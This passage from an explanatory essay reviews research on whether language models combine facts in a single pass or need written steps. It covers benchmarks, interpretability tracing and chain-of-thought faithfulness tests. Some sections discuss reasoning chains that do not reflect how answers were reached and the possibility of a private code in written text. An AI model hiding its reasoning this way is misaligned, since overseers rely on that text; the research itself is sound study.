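In one of them, the model had to add two recalled numbers, such as the age at which someone died and the atomic number of an element. Neither fact depends on the other, so the network can look up both at the same time. In the other, the prompt contained a table for every hop, such as a list of years with the physics laureate for each. The model had to follow the chain from table to table but did not have to recall any facts.

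| What Claude Opus 4.5 had to do | Correct |
|---|---|
| Recall one fact | 99.7% |
| Recall two numbers and add them | 85.7% |
| Recall two numbers, add them, and name the element with that atomic number | 7.3% |
| Follow two or three steps through tables in the prompt | 100% |
| Follow four steps through tables in the prompt | Over 75% |

(In all but the single-fact test, the prompt repeated the problem. In the table tests, it repeated the tables too.)

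Opus 4.5 could recall the facts and follow a chain, but it mostly couldn't use a result it had just worked out to recall a fact. It almost always identified the element correctly when the question gave the atomic number, but nearly always failed when it had to work out the number by addition without writing it down. The two versions didn't use exactly the same facts, but that can hardly explain a fall from 86 per cent to 7 per cent.

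This fits the explanation Balesni and colleagues suggested for invented facts, that a network can't readily use as an input what it has produced as an output. It also fits the experiments in which networks needed a second copy of a fact for the second step. Gemini 3 Pro had the same difficulty to a lesser degree, scoring 89 per cent on sums and 36 per cent on naming the element.

Models are also limited at recalling facts side by side. Greenblatt had expected them to be much better at adding N recalled numbers than at answering N-hop questions, but the difference was smaller than he expected. The errors in the sums were often small, though. When Gemini had to recall and add six numbers, with a typical total close to 300, three quarters of its answers were within 10 of the correct one. A model can therefore get the sum wrong after doing most of the work correctly. In a chain of look-ups, an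 error of one in the first number leads to a different element or state, and the final answer doesn't show how close the model came.

### Leo Gao's prediction

In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would continue to have trouble combining facts without written steps. To test this, he opened a market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, titled *Will a big transformer LM compose these facts without chain of thought*. A model had until the end of 2025 to give the sum of uranium's atomic number and the mathematician Leonhard Euler's age at death. It had to be recognisably a transformer and answer without any working, with no training on similar combinations of facts and no examples of them in the prompt.

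One user later reported that Google's Gemini had given the right answer. Gao replied with a question that was no harder, and Gemini's answer was far off. He wanted to know whether models could combine simple facts in general, so he argued that a model's accuracy on the combination should be close to 99 per cent, about as high as its recall and arithmetic allow. He wrote that a score of only 70 per cent "means something is wrong".

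Greenblatt tested Gao's question on newer models. Opus 4.5 answered it correctly 128 times out of 128, with no examples in the prompt. On a collection of similar questions, it got 64.7 per cent right when each question appeared once in the prompt and 84.7 per cent when it was repeated five times, which Gao's rules seem to permit. Greenblatt concluded that Gao's prediction was wrong, and it was wrong for the question Gao asked. But at the end of 2025 models were still some way short of the 99 per cent standard that Gao set in the discussion.

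Gao had also asked the harder question of which element's atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 got this wrong every time, while Gemini 3 Pro got it right in 20 per cent of attempts without filler and 80 per cent with it. Greenblatt counted this as a success as well, although he had mostly used example questions to keep Gemini from reasoning, and he acknowledged that the rules probably exclude such examples.

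Like the table of Opus 4.5's scores, Gao's two questions show that the number of facts a question requires predicts its difficulty poorly. Both questions require two numbers and a sum. The second replaces an atomic number with the number of faces on a cube, which is common knowledge, but it is harder because it requires a look-up after the sum.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Early tests suggested that it could solve much harder problems than its predecessors without writing out any reasoning. Rohan Subramani at first suspected that OpenAI had trained it on the test problems, so he wrote his own questions. He ran 24 prompts on Astra and on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, at least 20 times each, and instructed the models to give the final answer on the first token. OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens for any reply.

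Four of the prompts identify a capital city in different ways but end with the same steps. The model must find the inventor the city's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number.

| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
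| As the capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" for Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Each row adds one step to the row above. The last step is very easy by itself, since Einstein's birthplace is among the best-known facts about him, but adding it lowered Astra's accuracy from 62 per cent to 20. Even the 20 per cent may overstate Astra's ability, because most surnames have between four and ten letters. A model that understood only the form of the question could guess among about seven elements and be right one time in seven. Greenblatt's questions are much less vulnerable to this kind of guessing.

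However, more steps don't always make a question harder. Astra always succeeded when Subramani asked for the most famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used for sake. It also always succeeded on a longer version that described sake as the national drink of a country, and the country by its flag. Sol got 0 and 5 per cent on these. Perhaps a red disc on a white field suggests Japan so directly that identifying the country takes almost no computation. Subramani acknowledges that Astra may answer some of these questions without going through every step, though he thinks this unlikely for most of them.

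He estimates Astra's limit at about four or five hops when at least one of the facts is somewhat rare, and Sol's at two or three. This is a rough estimate from a small set of prompts, and he chose the ones he discusses because he found them instructive. Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports a more systematic test, on 37 sets of tasks that models had to do without written reasoning. In a look-up task with up to ten hops, Astra got all 1,000 questions right, while GPT-5.5 got 63 per cent right. Scores also rose from 44 to 100 per cent on a set of causal reasoning questions and from 39 to 77 per cent on competition mathematics. But Astra solved only 31 per cent of the sudokus and 15 per cent of the KenKens, a similar number puzzle.

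The same researchers estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model gets right half the time. They estimate 3 minutes for GPT-5.5 without written steps, and between 8 minutes and an hour for Astra. Using data up to April 2026, they had predicted that the horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a separate measurement by Britain's AI Security Institute, which found a horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra on mathematics problems, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

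Their range for Astra depends on a questionable assumption. Astra did so well on the existing tasks that the calculation gave two and a half hours, with almost no upper limit. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary sets of longer tasks and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. One reader objected that nobody knows whether it would fail them. The direction of the change is clear, since it also appears in the raw scores, but the number of minutes is uncertain. That number is also a poor measure of how well Astra combines facts. Subramani points out that people who know the facts could answer his questions in under two minutes, and Astra fails some of them.

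Nobody outside OpenAI knows for certain why Astra improved so much. Subramani suspects looping, which would make facts stored in the early layers available again after the network had found the bridge, as in the small looped networks that could combine facts they had never seen together. But Raschka treats Astra's looped design as a rumour. According to Subramani, OpenAI's explanation is that the model is simply more intelligent. He replies that some specific mechanism must let it retrieve more facts in a row. This seems right, though training could have produced that mechanism in ordinary layers. If Astra does loop, all the rounds at one position belong to a single forward pass, because the model generates no tokens between them.

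These are the most recent figures on natural facts, and they cover two OpenAI models. Greenblatt's larger and more careful set covers models up to Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. There don't seem to be results for Astra on his questions, or comparable results for later Claude and Gemini models. Subramani mentions that it may be hard to get Claude models to answer without any reasoning.

### Which inferences need written steps

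Given these results, the first premise of the argument about sequences, that no single pass draws the inference, must be stated for a particular model, prompt and set of facts. GPT-4 immediately answered about one in ten of Greenblatt's two-hop questions, and Gemini 3 Pro more than half. Gemini usually failed Gao's harder question when the prompt ended with the question, but usually solved it when the prompt also included a count to 300. The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is probably no longer a good example of an inference that the leading models can't draw in a single pass, because it combines only two facts, both famous.

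It also isn't always clear whether a pass has drawn an inference. All the samples for one prompt start from the same probabilities, so when Astra names the right element in 31 of 50 attempts, the pass that begins the answer has given it a probability of roughly 62 per cent. List and Pettit's theory, however, is about judgments that are either made or not made. If a pass counts as drawing the inference whenever the right answer is the most probable one, it could count with a probability of only 30 per cent, as long as each wrong answer was less probable.

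Suppose GPT-4 and Astra write the same sentences on the way to the same answer, but only Astra could have reached that answer in a single pass. If a chain-level attitude requires that no single pass could have reached the conclusion, GPT-4's chain may have one while Astra's identical chain does not. This is strange but not contradictory, and group-agency theory already accepts something similar. Two courts can issue identical rulings even if only one has a judge who personally accepts every part of the ruling. Under this requirement, nobody can identify a chain-level attitude from the text alone.

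One can read these results as evidence that the gap is closing. Press and colleagues found that larger models were no better at combining what they knew, but this is no longer true. Opus 4.5 handled sums of two recalled facts in most cases, and Astra correctly answered the Belgrade question, which takes at least three steps, every time. A philosophical claim based on this kind of failure could lose its support when the next model is released.

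But the gap also reappears when the questions get longer. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 per cent of the two-hop questions and almost none of the four-hop ones. Astra's accuracy fell from 100 per cent to 20 per cent over three added steps. One would expect this from the small networks that Yao and colleagues trained, where each further hop required more layers and multiplied the training data needed. A network with a fixed number of layers can't answer questions of every length unless it can do the steps in parallel.

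I think the record supports both readings, because they answer different questions.

Later models have mostly done better at any given number of hops, but every model tested on natural facts has failed at some number of hops. The first premise depends only on those failures, so it still holds, but the examples that support it are now longer and more obscure questions.

Written steps remain useful when single passes improve. Allen-Zhu points out that a model that takes two hops for every step it writes could, in principle, reason twice as deep with a chain of the same length. The chain would state only every second conclusion, and single passes would draw the ones in between. The model would need the chain only for conclusions more than two hops away.

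## Where each step happens inside the network

If a model can't name the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*, it may never have retrieved Lennon, or it may have retrieved him and then failed to look up his spouse. The wrong answer alone doesn't show which happened, but researchers with access to the network's internal states can often tell.

### How researchers read and change internal states

At every position, each layer outputs a vector called a hidden state. The network normally converts only the last layer's hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A method called the logit lens applies the same conversion to a state from an earlier layer, such as layer 20. If "John" then gets a high probability at the position of "Imagine", the state probably encodes Lennon. The logit lens is unreliable in early layers, which encode information in a different format. It also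 gives probabilities only for single tokens, so a high probability for "John" doesn't distinguish John Lennon from John Wayne.

Another method, Patchscopes, has the model describe the state in words. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) used a prompt that briefly describes Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and ends with the placeholder "x". They replaced the state at "x" with one copied from a two-hop question, such as the one about *Imagine*. If the model then described John Lennon, they concluded that the copied state encoded him.

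Researchers can also train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the bridge entity from the state. In an example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), a model wrote that PopCap Games developed the game *Plane Crazy*, but a probe on its internal states ranked the correct developer, InnerWorkings, higher.

A network may encode information without using it. To test whether the network uses a state, researchers change the state and check whether the answer changes. In activation patching, they replace a state with one from another prompt or another layer. They can also block attention between two positions.

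### Retrieving the bridge and using it

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested the two hops separately in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using 45,595 prompts of 52 kinds.

For the first hop, the researchers compared prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" with the same prompts naming a different song, such as "Thriller". If the network identifies the singer of "Superstition", the logit lens should give Stevie Wonder's name a higher probability in the first version. For the second hop, they adjusted the network's internal state slightly to make Wonder's name more probable, then checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Each test would succeed half the time by chance.

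At the best layer, the first test succeeded for 71 per cent of prompts in the smallest model and 78 per cent in the largest. The second succeeded for 64 per cent in the smallest and 61 per cent in the largest. The larger model therefore retrieved the bridge more often but was no more likely to use it. This may explain why the compositionality gap did not shrink in larger GPT-3 models.

The averages combine very different results for different kinds of prompt. When a prompt identified a country by its national anthem and asked for its president, the largest model passed the first test every time and the second 82 per cent of the time. For many other kinds of prompt, there was little sign that the model used the bridge.

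Both tests provide fairly weak evidence, because they record only the direction of a change. A tiny increase counts as much as a large one, and the model doesn't have to answer correctly. The tests may also miss some reasoning, since they examine one layer at a time and the network may spread a step over several layers.

### A second lookup that starts too late

Biran and colleagues looked for the layers where each hop happens. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata and tested six open models. For each model, they removed questions it could answer by a shortcut, such as when it output "Yoko Ono" for "the spouse of Imagine". They then compared questions the model answered correctly with questions it got wrong even though it could recall both facts.

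They found three stages. The lower layers retrieve Lennon at the position of "Imagine". Attention then carries information about him to the last word of the question, mostly in the middle layers. Finally, the layers above these retrieve Ono at that position.

Biran and colleagues tested the explanation that the second lookup starts too late, above the layers that store the second fact. They took a state from a later layer, put it back into an earlier layer at the same position, and ran the rest of the network again. This method, which they call back-patching, lets the lower layers use information computed in the upper layers.

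| Model | Layers | Bridge first readable, correct answers | Bridge first readable, wrong answers | Wrong answers repaired from the last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | Layer 8.9 | Layer 9.1 | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | Layer 7.7 | Layer 7.4 | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | Layer 8.9 | Layer 11.9 | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | Layer 27.1 | Layer 29.2 | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | Layer 5.4 | Layer 4.9 | 56% |
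| Pythia 12B | 36 | Layer 5.0 | Layer 6.3 | 62% |

(The layer numbers are averages over the questions for which Patchscopes could find the bridge at the end of the first description, such as the word "Imagine".)

The repairs made by back-patching are the better evidence. Back-patching adds no facts and changes no weights, so the model already had what it needed. At the last word, the most successful repairs in Llama 2 13B moved a state from the upper layers to the lower ones, as the explanation predicts.

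However, Biran and colleagues counted a question as repaired if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A network with 32 layers has 496 pairs, so some repairs may have been luck, and nobody could have known in advance which pair to use. Back-patching also gives the network more layers to compute with, which could help even if the facts were stored in the right place. The timing figures are even less convincing, because the bridge appeared later in the wrong answers in four of the models but slightly earlier in the other two.

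### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In some cases, researchers have traced both steps through a successful answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin".

To see how Haiku did this, the researchers trained a second network to imitate its perceptrons, using 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. They then traced which features affected which others. The features for Dallas activated those for Texas, and the word "capital" activated features that make the model more likely to name a capital. Together these led to "Austin". The Dallas features also contributed to "Austin" directly, without going through Texas.

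Since the second network only approximates Haiku, the researchers checked the result by changing Haiku's own states. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened too, and the model named other state capitals. They also replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer, so the model must have been using the state to find the capital.

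This is strong evidence that Haiku can complete both hops before it writes anything, but it doesn't show how often Haiku does so. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from the successes.

### Later Claude models

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a larger test on three newer models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5). It introduces a refined logit lens that estimates how a small change in the state at each layer affects the words the model goes on to produce, averaged over a thousand texts. This corrects for differences in format between layers.

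One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Using the new lens, the researchers found "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. When they swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop prompts, these swaps produced the answer that matched the new intermediate concept 54% of the time in Haiku and 70% in both Sonnet and Opus.

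The researchers also swapped the answers directly, to check whether swapping the animals had worked only because the direction for "ant" already contained some trace of "6". Swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answers, so the model seems to have used the animal before computing the number of legs. When a swap failed, the model may have been using a shortcut, or the lens may have missed part of the model's representation of the intermediate concept, since the lens covers only concepts with single-token names.

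The same researchers also traced a calculation with two intermediate results. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 answered 49. At the final position, 21 reached the top of the lens's ranking about 71 per cent of the way up the network, 42 a little later, and 49 only in the last layers. Patching experiments confirmed that these depths mattered for the calculation.

Another result may help explain why some bridges are harder than others. In prompts that named a country, month, animal or number, the researchers swapped that concept for another of the same kind. The swap changed the answer as expected in 76 of 192 trials, working best for countries and poorly for number words. This matches the tests on deployed models, where countries made much easier bridges than years. Perhaps models encode a number in a form that fewer later steps can use. The researchers couldn't tell whether the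 models work with small numbers in some other way or the lens reads numbers badly.

Other tracing work from 2026 is less informative about individual hops. Wang, Wang and colleagues (*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, 2026) compared internal activity across 24 benchmarks and found systematic differences between tasks that mainly need recall and those that mainly need reasoning, but they make no causal claims and don't locate separate steps. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) reports a rough division between layers in GPT-2 Large, a much older model. The early layers retrieve the first fact, and a group of middle layers may combine it with the second.

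### Longer questions

The answers to successive hops don't always become readable in order across the layers. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four hops. With two hops, the bridge became readable before the answer, as expected. But in four-hop questions that Llama answered correctly, the final answer became readable at the last word earlier (layer 4.2 on average) than the first bridge did at its own position (layer 5.6).

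A network that used each fact to find the next couldn't produce this order. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network instead recalls many likely facts at once, guided by the wording of the question, and that later layers select among them. On this view, an early trace of the answer is something like a guess based on that wording.

But an early trace needn't be the result of any reasoning. If a question ends by asking for a continent or an official language, a few answers are likely whatever came before. Liu and colleagues found that disrupting the early states at the last few words affected the weaker GPT-J much more than Llama, which depended more on the position of the entity named in the question. So the stronger model seems to have relied less on guesses from the final words. It isn't known whether this holds for much larger models, but the finding means that a correct answer to a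 long question is poor evidence that the network went through every hop.

### What changes when the model writes the name

Patchscopes first found Lennon or another bridge at about layer 35 of Llama 3 70B's 80 layers, on average, in correctly answered questions where it could find the bridge at the last word. That leaves 45 layers for the second lookup. If the model writes the name, it then processes that name from the first layer, so the second lookup can use all 80 layers, including any lower ones that store facts about Lennon.

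Balesni and colleagues tried training invented facts into the right order of layers, but it barely helped. This suggests that timing is not the only obstacle and that the form in which the bridge reaches the second lookup also matters.

Zhang and colleagues found further evidence for their view that training on single facts teaches the upper layers only to pass on a finished answer. Their eight-layer network had usually identified the bridge by layer 5. A linear formula could reproduce almost perfectly what the later layers did with single facts. Such a formula worked much less well for two-hop questions, where those layers have to combine the bridge with another relation.

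Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, separated timing from form more directly. One experiment replaced the state at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of [person]" with one taken from the sentence "This is about Japan", which encoded the country as the model reads it in ordinary text. Inserting this state between layers 2 and 10 in Qwen2.5-7B, or between layers 6 and 12 in Qwen3-8B, recovered 60 to 90 per cent of the accuracy that the models reached when the question named the country. Inserting it at late layers didn't help, so timing matters.

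In another experiment, Shi fine-tuned models on new facts, such as that a person is now a citizen of Japan. The models could state the new fact but still struggled to name the head of state of that person's country. The network's internal representation of the phrase for the person's country was no closer to its representation of Japan than before training.

He then added a training objective that pulled the state for this phrase towards one of several targets, always at the same layer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the results on two-hop questions were as follows:

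| Target for the bridge's state | Correct |
|---|---|
| No target (ordinary fine-tuning) | 30% |
| The direction that makes the model output the name | 22–23% |
| The vector for the name at the network's input | 25–27% |
| The state the model is in after reading the name | 71% |

(For the two middle rows, the figures are the range over the three models he tested.)

The only target that worked was the model's own state after reading the bridge's name. This helps explain why Balesni and colleagues' extra training objective failed, since it pulled the model's representation of the bridge towards the name as an output or an input. On Balesni and colleagues' questions about invented people and real bridges, Shi's method raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 17 to 49 per cent. The model got 67 per cent right when the question named the bridge.

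These results suggest that the input vector for "Japan" fails as a target at layer 24 because the network normally receives that vector at the bottom of the stack, where the lower layers turn it into a state that later steps can use. A written token succeeds because it goes through those layers. Writing the bridge therefore removes both obstacles, since the name arrives early and in a form the network has learned to process, but its success doesn't show which obstacle caused the original failure. Writing also isn't the only remedy, since Shi's models combined the facts without generating any intermediate text.

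### What each pass contributes

When a model works through the question about *Imagine* in writing, it completes the first lookup in one pass and the second in a later pass. When it answers correctly at once, it completes both lookups during the parallel reading of the prompt, but often in separate passes. In the sequence that Biran and colleagues describe, the model finds Lennon in the pass at "Imagine", then uses attention to bring that result into the pass at the last word, where it finds Ono. The lookups are divided as in the written version, but the intermediate result travels through the cache instead of the text.

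In other cases, more of the work is visible at one position. Patchscopes could often find the bridge at the last word as well, and in Opus 4.5's calculation both intermediate results and the answer appeared in order at the final position. Earlier positions may have contributed to the calculation, but the last pass completed at least the later stages by itself. A single pass can therefore carry out several dependent steps and give the conclusion.

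## What happens when the written steps are changed, removed or replaced by filler

A model usually gets more questions right when it writes out its steps, but that doesn't show that the steps led to the answer. The model could have reached its answer while reading the question and then written a justification, in which case the sequence would at most record an inference already made. To test this, researchers change the steps, remove them or replace them with meaningless tokens, and see what the model answers.

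Written steps are faithful to the degree that they produced the answer, whether or not they are correct. A model can write a valid proof that it did not use to reach its answer, and it can reach a wrong answer by following a mistake it wrote down.

### Content, hidden states or extra computation

Suppose a model writes "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon" before it names his spouse. Any of three things could explain why its answer improves. The text now contains the bridge entity, John Lennon. Later passes can attend to the hidden states computed at the additional positions. The model has also done more computation than an immediate answer would have taken.

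Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, a position paper, treats them as rival hypotheses that make different predictions:

- If the content of the text matters most, changing a relevant step should change the answer, and meaningless text of the same length shouldn't help.
- If hidden states matter most, changing them should affect the answer even when the text is incomplete or misleading, and researchers should often be able to detect the answer in them before the model writes it.
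- If extra computation matters most, other ways of spending the same amount, such as sampling several answers and taking the most common, should help about as much.

Wang argues that researchers should study hidden states by default. Written steps are often unfaithful, hidden states can reveal whether an answer is correct before the model has finished writing, and adjusting a few internal features can improve reasoning without any written steps. Wang makes exceptions for tasks that force the model to rely on its text and tasks where success depends mostly on searching through many possibilities.

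Wang points out that most experiments can't distinguish between the hypotheses because they compare a written chain with an immediate answer, and the two differ in text, hidden states and amount of computation.

The hypothesis that the text carries an inference overlaps with the hypothesis that the hidden states carry it. The network computes its hidden states from the tokens, so editing the text also changes those states, and the text can affect the answer only through them. Evidence that the hidden states carry an inference therefore isn't necessarily evidence against the text carrying it. The experiments can test whether later forward passes depend on what the text states or could get the same information from the question.

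### Cutting chains short and inserting mistakes

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the early tests that later researchers have built on. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 chains of thought for each question. The chains were typically about four sentences long.

In one question, 30 per cent of a fictional population own a television, and 24 per cent of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly answered that 7.2 per cent of the population own at least four. The researchers cut off written reasoning like this after each sentence and asked the model to answer immediately. In a separate test, another model inserted a mistake into one sentence, and the original model continued the reasoning. When the mistake changed 24 per cent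 to 20, the model went on to calculate 6 per cent. That wasn't one of the options, so it chose 4.67 per cent, although the correct option, 7.2, was slightly closer to 6.

| Questions | Correct without a chain | Correct with a chain | Answers changed by cutting the chain | Answers changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| Logic puzzles (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
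| Exams in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

(The last two columns are averages over the different places where the researchers cut or altered the chain.)

The chain made almost no difference to the model's answers on easy science questions, but removing the whole chain changed more than 60 per cent of the answers on algebra. On logic puzzles, cutting the chain changed about a quarter of the answers, even though the chain hardly raised accuracy, so a chain can influence answers without improving them.

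If the answer stays the same after steps are removed, the model could have reached it without them, though it may still have used them when they were there. In all eight sets of questions, adding mistakes changed more answers than removing steps did, which suggests that the model sometimes followed text it didn't need. Part of this difference may be due to chance, because the model wrote a new ending after each mistake, and its chains vary from one attempt to the next.

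Lanham and colleagues also had a model reword the steps, and accuracy stayed about the same. When they replaced the steps with rows of dots, accuracy was no better than when the model answered immediately. For this model, the benefit came from the content of the steps, not from their exact wording or the extra tokens.

How much a model relies on its chain depends on how well it can answer without one. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a chain more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Models also relied less on the chain for easier sums. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) applies the same tests across languages and reports that chains are more faithful in languages with fewer resources, although the pattern differs between tests. The explanation may be similar, since models tend to be weaker in languages with little training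 text.

### Reasoning models that start from a flawed argument

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested 12 open models trained to write long reasoning before they answer, using 7,186 problems. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote a subtly flawed argument for a particular wrong answer. The study placed this argument at the start of the tested model's reasoning, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. It counted only cases where the model's original reasoning had reached a different conclusion.

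A model counted as faithful on a problem if it met two conditions. First, its reasoning and answer had to agree, with and without the flawed argument, unless the model pointed out which step it was rejecting and why. Second, the flawed argument had to change the conclusion of the model's reasoning or its answer. By this standard, 49.7 per cent of the outputs were unfaithful. Models met the standard on 70 per cent of legal questions, but on 28 per cent of mathematics and 24 per cent of programming problems.

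Most failures were inconsistencies. For example, a model might follow the flawed argument in its reasoning and then give the correct answer without explanation, which Han and colleagues call a silent correction. The Qwen and DeepSeek models tended to contradict their reasoning at the end like this. OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Magistral often dropped the flawed argument as soon as they began to write. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) separates these two kinds of failure by testing whether the conclusion of the reasoning depends on the earlier steps and whether the final answer depends on the reasoning.

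A silent correction shows that the model had another way to reach its answer, which isn't surprising when the question is still in its context. It doesn't show that the model would have ignored its own, sounder steps, so the figure of 49.7 per cent doesn't mean that half of all written reasoning goes unused. The definition is also too strict in one respect. Most people would call it good reasoning when a model notices the flaw, explains it and returns to its original answer, but the definition counts this as unfaithful because neither the model's conclusion nor its answer has changed.

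Training seems to matter more than size. In two families of 7-billion-parameter models, versions trained only on worked examples were faithful about 60 per cent of the time. After further training that mainly rewarded correct answers, the figure fell to 46 per cent in one family and 51 in the other. This makes sense if such training rewards a correct answer even when the model's text leads to a different one.

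Some researchers test for omissions instead. They put a hint in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and call the chain unfaithful if the model follows the hint without mentioning it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such a chain can still be faithful. It replaces the whole chain with three dots and, if the answer changes, concludes that the chain contributed to it. This limited conclusion seems right, because a chain can affect the answer even when it doesn't mention that the hint did too.

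### Changing a number in the middle of a calculation

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, provide the clearest case of an inference that depends on written text. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to do long multiplication and to find the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers. Without written steps, the model struggled even with three-digit multiplication and failed completely on larger numbers, but with them it was almost always right.

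The researchers then changed one number in a chain, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. When the model multiplied 8,493 by 7, it began with 3 × 7 = 21, so it wrote down 1 and carried 2. The researchers changed the carried 2 to a 4. The model added 4 to the next product, 63, and got 59,471 instead of 59,451, which is what someone following the altered steps would get.

In the grid problem, the model writes a running total for each square by adding the square's number to the larger of the totals above it and to its left. For example, if a square's number is 7, the total above it is 79 and the total to its left is 117, then its own total is 124. If someone changes the 117 to 187, the square's total should become 194, and later totals may change too. The model's output matched such predictions more often for grids than for multiplication.

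The most common failures were shortcuts. In one multiplication by 1,000, the researchers changed a carried 0 to a 9. The model changed the next digit accordingly but then wrote the usual result without using the altered digit, apparently by copying the number it was multiplying.

These edits change only one value and keep the amount of computation nearly constant, so extra computation can't explain the results. They come close to the evidence Wang requires to show that content matters. However, Zhu and colleagues tested only one small model, which they had trained on these exact procedures. A general-purpose model that chooses its own steps might rely on them less.

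The model needed its intermediate results back as input, but not the English words around them. It did about as well when the researchers removed words such as "carry" and "digit" from the chains. It also did about as well on multiplication when single vectors replaced the written digits of intermediate results, though accuracy on one size of grid fell by 9 per cent. These vectors re-entered the network at the bottom, as a written token does.

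The model also needed stored values at short enough intervals. When the researchers merged neighbouring totals in the grid, the model sometimes had to do three operations between stored values instead of one. It could still handle one- and two-digit numbers, but its accuracy on larger numbers fell almost to zero.

### A text can be necessary without being an explanation

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to someone solving a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory is wiped every ten seconds, and they can add one word to the board before each wipe. Anything they need later has to be on the board, but the writing need not show how they worked it out, and it could be in a private code.

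They illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number after the first depends on all the earlier ones, so a program that writes the sequence needs 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 to calculate 42. But you can't tell from those numbers how the program calculates 42. It would work equally well if it calculated two numbers at a time and wrote only every second one, or if it added 10 to everything it wrote, giving 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and subtracted the 10s when it read them back.

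This is a good argument that a text can be essential to a result without being a faithful account of it. It doesn't show that language models use a private code. The rewording test showed no sign of one in the model that Lanham and colleagues studied, and the numbers in Zhu and colleagues' chains worked as a reader would expect. Ordinary chains seem more likely to be incomplete than to mean something else entirely.

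### Dots that help

A chain can help for reasons other than its content. Replacing it with dots removed the benefit in the 2023 work, but Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that the benefit can remain. They trained a four-layer transformer to detect whether a list contains three numbers whose digits in each position add up to a multiple of 10. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three do, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10.

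With 12 three-digit items, networks that answered immediately scored 66 per cent, close to guessing, even after five times as much training. Networks that first received a row of dots scored 100 per cent. The dots can help because each gives the network a position in which to add one pair of items. The next layer can then check all the sums at once for a third item that brings the total to zero.

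The networks learned to use the dots only when trained on a mix of examples, some with the sums of all the pairs written out and others with dots instead. Networks trained with dots alone did no better than networks without dots. In eight out of nine runs, adding examples whose written steps depended on one another didn't help either. Pfau and colleagues therefore thought that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from dots.

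Larger models have since learned to use filler without special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt reported that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on fairly easy competition mathematics from 45 to 51 per cent. The gain was about the same when the prompt described the filler as a distraction, so it probably didn't come from telling the model to use the filler. Filler also nearly doubled Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on Greenblatt's three-hop questions about natural facts.

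### Finding the missing steps behind the dots

Greenblatt could see only the models' answers. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied open models, whose internal states they could read and change. The table gives accuracy with and without filler.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to a recalled fact | 54% → 72% | Not reported |
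| Add two recalled facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
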